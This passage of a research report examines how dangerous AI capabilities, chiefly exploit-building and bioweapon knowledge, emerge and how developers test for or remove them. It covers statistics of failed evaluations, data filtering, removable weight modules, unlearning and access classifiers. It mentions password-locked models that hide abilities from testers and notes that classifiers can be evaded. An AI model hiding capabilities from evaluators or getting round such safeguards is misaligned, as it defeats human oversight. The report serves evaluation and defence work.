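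Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for problems that the base model could not solve at all. They used puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so the model could not have seen any solutions. The base model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model never received a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each check that a program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved under 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

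In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that even standard training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. But the trained model could no longer solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. When they trained only on problems that went unsolved in eight attempts, by making the failed answers less likely, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks.

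Problem difficulty explains much of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with two to ten steps. Reinforcement learning did not raise pass@128 on problems of that length, which the models could already solve. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps did raise it, both on those problems and on problems with up to 20 steps. The models still needed some relevant pretraining. In a related experiment, they could learn to handle a new kind of story problem if it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it made up 0.1%. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning taught a model to chain together more sub-problems than before, but only if it had already seen some short chains.

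How much training a model gets also matters. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models on puzzles in which the usual tool sometimes stops working. When the pretraining data contained few examples of switching tools at the right moment, none of the runs learned to switch with the original amount of reinforcement learning, but 15 out of 20 did with four to eight times as much. The researchers could predict the odds that a run would learn to switch before reinforcement learning began, based on how often the base model was likely to succeed by switching.

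On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes common, though it can also add skills slightly beyond what the model can already do. The largest model in these experiments had about 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading companies' much larger training runs. Testers should still take a success rate of one in 1,000 seriously, because further training could make an ability reliable even if it is now so weak that a user might never notice it.

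### What a failed test rules out

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 100 times in a row. If its true chance of success in each attempt is p, the chance of seeing 100 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A model that succeeds 3% of the time would therefore still fail the whole test about one time in 20. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time would fail it about nine times in ten. Over 10,000 attempts, though, that second model would almost certainly succeed at least once:

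1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

For longer tests, the highest remaining rate is about 3 divided by the number of failures:

| Failures in a row | Highest rate left open | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 later attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26% |

A tester would need to see about 584,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that an attacker with 10,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success. Few evaluators could run that many attempts at a task that takes hours.

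The calculation also generously assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker will do no better than the tester did. Repeating a bad prompt 100 times mainly shows that the prompt is bad. For example, repeating the worst prompt would never have revealed how well Veo 3 could solve symmetry puzzles. Testers with 100 attempts would usually learn more by trying ten different prompts ten times each.

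### What evaluators do about it

Evaluators can make a low score more informative by reporting a curve of scores against the amount of computing used, instead of a single score, and by describing the tools, feedback and number of submissions allowed, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. If the curve is still rising at the end, readers can see that the test stopped too early. When comparing an old model with a new one, evaluators should test both across the same wide range of budgets.

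*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that a published score depends on the scaffold (the tools and programs around the model) as well as the model itself, so two teams can get different results from equally good models. It notes that METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, treats its own published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

Average scores are also the wrong measure of the worst a model could do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends trying a small number of long, realistic tasks and having people step in when an irrelevant obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the model. This is impractical for hundreds of tasks, but a few successes are enough to show that an ability exists.

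By 2024, major developers had said they planned to fine-tune models when testing for dangerous skills, and the password experiments suggest that this is worth doing. Davidson and colleagues also proposed a safety buffer, where protective measures would start at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. This leaves room for improvements that people discover after release.

All of these methods except the buffer need someone to choose a task. To find abilities nobody has thought of, developers still rely mostly on letting many people with different interests try the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 and GPT-4o. Doing this before general release gives the developer time to respond to what the testers find.

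Evaluators can also word negative results more carefully. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about what a model can do is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it doesn't include details of how the model was tested. "The model cannot do this" is much harder to support than "the model failed 100 times with these ten prompts, these tools and 10 million tokens per attempt".

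## Leaving dangerous capabilities out on purpose

Tests can find a dangerous ability only once a model has it. Developers would rather build models that never acquire it, and some have tried. A pessimistic argument holds that they can't succeed:

1. A dangerous ability consists of the same skills and knowledge as useful abilities.
2. Training a model for the useful abilities gives it those components.
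3. Developers cannot remove the components without losing the useful abilities.
4. So a developer that wants the useful abilities cannot avoid the dangerous one.

Building exploits fits the argument best. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the computer's memory will contain at each moment, and keep trying things until one works. Programmers do all of this when they fix a crash, so nobody would pay for a programming model that couldn't do it.

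Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a model that has the components can also combine them. GPT-3 got many multiplications wrong even though it could do the separate steps. A developer might therefore train a model on the components but not on combining them.

### Leaving out security tasks

Anthropic has tried to leave dangerous capabilities out of several models. It first tried to "differentially reduce" security skills, or weaken them more than other skills, in Claude Opus 4.7, released in spring 2026. For the next two Opus models, the company "intentionally avoided" training on cyber tasks at all, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026).

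The models improved at those tasks anyway. In the Firefox test, a model gets five attempts at each of 50 groups of known crashes. Opus 4.7 built three working exploits in the 250 attempts, Opus 4.8 built 22, and Opus 5, released eight weeks after Opus 4.8, built 131. The system card for Opus 5 compares it with Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest model for security work at the time. Anthropic ran these tests with safeguards off:

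| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Open-source programs (OSS-Fuzz): targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | About 80% |
| The same programs: targets with complete control, the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Chrome's code engine (ExploitBench): complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks (CyScenarioBench): challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

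Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. However, the UK's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated networks and concluded that the model performed similarly to Mythos 5. Opus 5 finished one network, The Last Ones, in eight of 10 attempts. On another, Doing Life, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had a way in.

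So leaving out security tasks did not keep the ability out. It may still have made the ability weaker than it would otherwise have been, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell, because the company has not published results for a second Opus 5 trained on security tasks. Mythos 5 is a poor substitute for that missing model:

- It may be larger. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models.
- Anthropic has not said whether it trained Mythos 5 on security tasks. If it didn't, the gap between the models has some other cause.
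- Opus 5 trained partly on text generated by other models. If some of that text came from a model with strong security skills, Opus 5 could have learned from it.
- Ordinary programming exercises may have included repairing security flaws, which would have given all three models relevant practice.

A small difference in general reliability could also produce the whole gap on Firefox. For the invented 50-step exploit used earlier to explain Mythos Preview's jump, the success rate per step is the 50th root of the success rate for exploits:

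| Model | Share of attempts that produced an exploit | Implied success rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 95.3% |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 98.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 99.8% |

The one piece of evidence that the omission had an effect is that Opus 5 is clearly worse than Mythos 5 at exploits, even though it is comparable on many of Anthropic's general tests and ahead on some. The omission probably reduced this skill somewhat, but general progress made up for the reduction within a few months.

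The first two premises therefore hold up well for hacking, as does the unstated premise about combining the components. The dispute over how Mythos Preview got its skills matters less here, because Anthropic says plainly that it avoided security tasks for the two Opus models. The third premise needs a different test, in which developers remove knowledge as well as practice.

### Leaving out knowledge

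Much of the research on removing knowledge concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter had two stages. A simple program searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and approved the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of them. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to discard. This used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the first stage flagged.

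O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, part of a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, to measure the effect of filtering the training data. When the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They scored somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but still worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers found no overall loss on tests outside biology. The filtered models still lacked the weapons-related knowledge after further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, though the researchers acknowledge that it is not a large amount in absolute terms.

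Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search engine could look up much of what its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with the search engine could look it up too, so the model would add little. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a long technical project where most of the work is understanding the search results.

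Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on a set of questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because there were four options to choose from, a model that knew nothing would score 25%, so the part of the score that reflected knowledge fell by a third:

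(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Even without filtering, the model would have learned little about the subject, so the filter had little to remove. The experiment also showed that it is hard to judge a filter in advance. The classifier that did best on test documents used a much stronger model, but when the researchers added it as a second check, the trained model's weapons score rose slightly. They had tested the classifiers on AI-generated documents, which may have differed too much from real web pages.

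### Filtering words instead of documents

A page about growing vegetables may contain one sentence about a disease. A developer who filters whole documents must either discard the whole page or keep that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed only the relevant tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Radford had led the work on GPT-2, and the paper cites that model's learning some French from scraps in English pages as a reason to filter in small pieces.

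The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models they could afford to train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They trained a classifier to label each token as medical or not, replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder, and did not train the model to predict them. They wanted the model to lose its knowledge of medicine but keep its knowledge of biology.

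Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less computing. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and did slightly worse in biology but not measurably worse in other subjects. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to about 30 times less computing. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model could learn to refuse questions about a subject that had been filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, their filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions.

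Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, but only by comparison with unfiltered models of the same size. A filtered model still improves at the missing subject as it grows, just more slowly. As an invented example, suppose that an ordinary model's loss on medical text is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing used for training, and that a filtered model's loss is proportional to C^(−0.025), with both curves starting from the same point at C = 1. A filtered model then matches an ordinary model trained with the square root of its computing:

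C^(−0.025) = (√C)^(−0.05)

At C = 10,000, the filtered model does as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with 100 times less compute. At C = 1,000,000, it matches one trained with 1,000 times less. Filtering is therefore ten times as effective by the researchers' measure, but the filtered model has also improved, with its loss on medical text falling by about 11%. A model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how it compares with an unfiltered model that nobody released, so a filter that works on a small model may not be enough for a large one.

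Developers of biological models also filter training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect of this exclusion has not been cleanly measured, because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without it. Other researchers have shown that the model can still gain some of the ability that the exclusion was meant to prevent.

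Companies reveal little about the filtering of their main models. Fortune (August 2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the pretraining data of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study that found one form of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Results from small research models may not carry over to commercial ones.

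### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering well requires accurate labels, which are expensive to produce. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that to catch 98% of hazardous documents, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had to flag so many others that 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Raising the threshold for flagging a document would lose less useful text but let more dangerous text through.

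Shilov and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, let the model read everything but controlled where it stored what it learned. They reserved some of the network's neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject, then trained the model in three ways:

- Text labelled as the unwanted subject could change only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as harmless trained the rest of the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
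- Text with no clear label could change everything.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Mislabelled text does less damage with this method than with a filter. Once the reserved weights are good at biology, for example, the model relies mostly on them to predict the text of an unlabelled page about biology, and most of what it learns from that page is stored in them.

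The researchers tested this by training a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removing biology. Training took about 6% more computing to reach the same level in other subjects. They then measured how much biology text a model needed to catch up with an ordinary one:

| How the researchers removed biology | Text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
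| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million tokens |
| Removing the reserved weights | 92 million tokens |

Removing the weights lasted as long as the strictest filter and did less harm to related subjects.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The researchers gave a model with 800 million parameters separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as never training on it. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the data, their method took out more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did.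 The pattern held for models with up to 5 billion parameters, but larger models still did better than smaller ones on the deleted subjects.

One of the four subjects was cybersecurity, but that result doesn't answer the pessimistic argument, because the researchers measured only how well the model predicted text about security, not whether it could break into anything. The general skill of reading and writing code stayed in the rest of the network. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. It also says that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

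Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model, between ordinary training steps, to predict such text badly. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have needed after filtering alone. This made the missing capability much harder to restore, though the test again involved medicine rather than a dangerous skill.

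### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning would take much less computation, because a developer could apply it to a finished model. RMU, which lasted only 13 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, came from the same researchers as the WMDP benchmark. It trains a model to respond to text about the unwanted subject with meaningless internal activity and to process other text as before. Another method, circuit breaking, pushes the model's internal response to such text away from its original response.

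These methods do well on WMDP. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions slightly more than filtering did, while filtering lowered them slightly more when the models could not compare the answers. Neither method harmed general knowledge much.

The results are much less durable. Further training, even on unrelated text, quickly undid circuit breaking. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained on data with the medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much text to recover medical knowledge as a model treated with RMU, and the difference grew with model size. Unlearning seems mostly to block access to knowledge that remains in the weights, much as password-locking does.

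WMDP is also a weak measure of how dangerous a model is. Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46% on its biology questions, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. Even a perfect version would test only whether a model knows certain facts, not whether it could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

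Unlearning can still help alongside filtering. Circuit breaking kept models from using hazardous information in their prompts, which filtering could not do. Models with both safeguards resisted the widest range of attacks, but none resisted every combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried. They also mixed false information about the subject into the training data, which often raised the models' scores, perhaps because it taught them what the questions were about.

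### Rare facts and general skills

Filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of biology and medicine, but has done less to stop them from producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on particular facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad subjects than on narrower behaviours.

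The same reasoning suggests that abilities that depend on rare facts are easier to leave out than abilities that depend on general skill. A model can't work out the usual dose of a drug from grammar, arithmetic and general chemistry, so it won't know the dose if no training document gives it. But a model can often build a general skill from other material. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM lost little of its ability to translate when researchers removed the translations they could find from its training data.

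Hacking looks more like translation than like knowledge of drug doses, because even if a developer removed every page about exploits, the model would still learn from ordinary code how programs use memory and how they fail. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists two open questions: whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as attacking and defending computers, and whether harmful abilities can arise from harmless data. The Opus models make it likely that hacking ability can arise this way. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains two copies of a strong programming model, one of them without any text or exercises about security, and compares the exploits they build.

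Biological weapons are a more hopeful case, and they show a weakness in the pessimistic argument. Its first premise must hold for every component of the dangerous ability. If even one necessary component has no important use elsewhere, a developer can remove it and leave the rest. Making a weapon takes general scientific skill, which developers want their models to have, but also specialised knowledge that few other users need. A model with the skill but not the knowledge would be much less help to an attacker.

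This protection weakens as models improve. A model that can search the web can look up missing facts unless they are secret or hard to find. A model good enough at science might also rediscover some of them. This would be harder in biology, where checking a guess often takes a laboratory, than in software, where the model can run the program. So the abilities that are hardest to leave out are probably also the easiest for a model to recover by itself.

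So the third premise is mostly false for abilities that depend on rare facts, at least in models up to a few billion parameters. No one has properly tested it for abilities that depend on general skill, but the indirect evidence supports it.

### Narrower systems, restricted access and stopping

One option for a developer that can't separate a dangerous ability from useful ones is to build narrower systems. AlphaFold 2 picked up an unplanned skill, but it was closely related to the planned one, and no amount of training on protein shapes would have taught the program to attack a computer. This helps less when the useful task and the dangerous one are nearly the same. A model that only writes software would be narrow by today's standards and could still build exploits. Companies would also give up a great deal, because one general model now does work that would otherwise need hundreds of separate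 ones.

Another option is to leave the ability in the model and restrict who can use it. The pessimistic argument doesn't rule this out, because it is about what a model can do, not what its users can get from it. Anthropic runs separate classifiers that detect and block prohibited requests. According to the Opus 4.8 system card, the model reproduced 78.8% of the known flaws in one benchmark with these safeguards off and 1.0% with them on. In the Firefox test, it scored zero with them on.

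For Opus 5, the company let all users search source code for flaws but blocked requests to write exploits. Searching for flaws is most of what defenders need. Security professionals can apply for a less restricted version through a verification programme. Removable modules could one day make this tiered access safer, because an ordinary user's copy would not contain the restricted knowledge.

A large advantage of restricted access over filtering is that a developer can change the rules the day it discovers a new ability. But determined people sometimes get around classifiers. Classifiers also do nothing about stolen or openly released weights, or about a rival company that sells an equally capable model without restrictions. What the developer leaves out before release matters much more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies.

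Filters, modules and classifiers work only if somebody names the dangerous subject first. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and developers may not notice them during training or even after release. It recommends assessing risks before release, giving outside experts access, and continuing to monitor models in use. A company in 2019 could not have filtered out step-by-step reasoning, since nobody expected it. Foresight is better for the dangers that worry people most, such as biological weapons and hacking, which developers have listed as risks for years. Most of the by-products counted in this report were also at least partly foreseen.

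Stopping or delaying training is the only option that doesn't require a company to identify dangerous abilities or separate them from others. Not training a model prevents unexpected abilities but also gives up useful ones, so the company needs some way to decide when the risk has become too high. Because tests can miss abilities, it has to stop well before models reach the level of ability it considers dangerous.

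If only one company leaves a dangerous capability out of its models, it mainly delays the capability's arrival, because other companies will probably develop it. In cybersecurity, a delay of even a few months gives software makers time to find and repair flaws. Such a short delay helps less in biology, where vaccines and treatments usually take years to develop.
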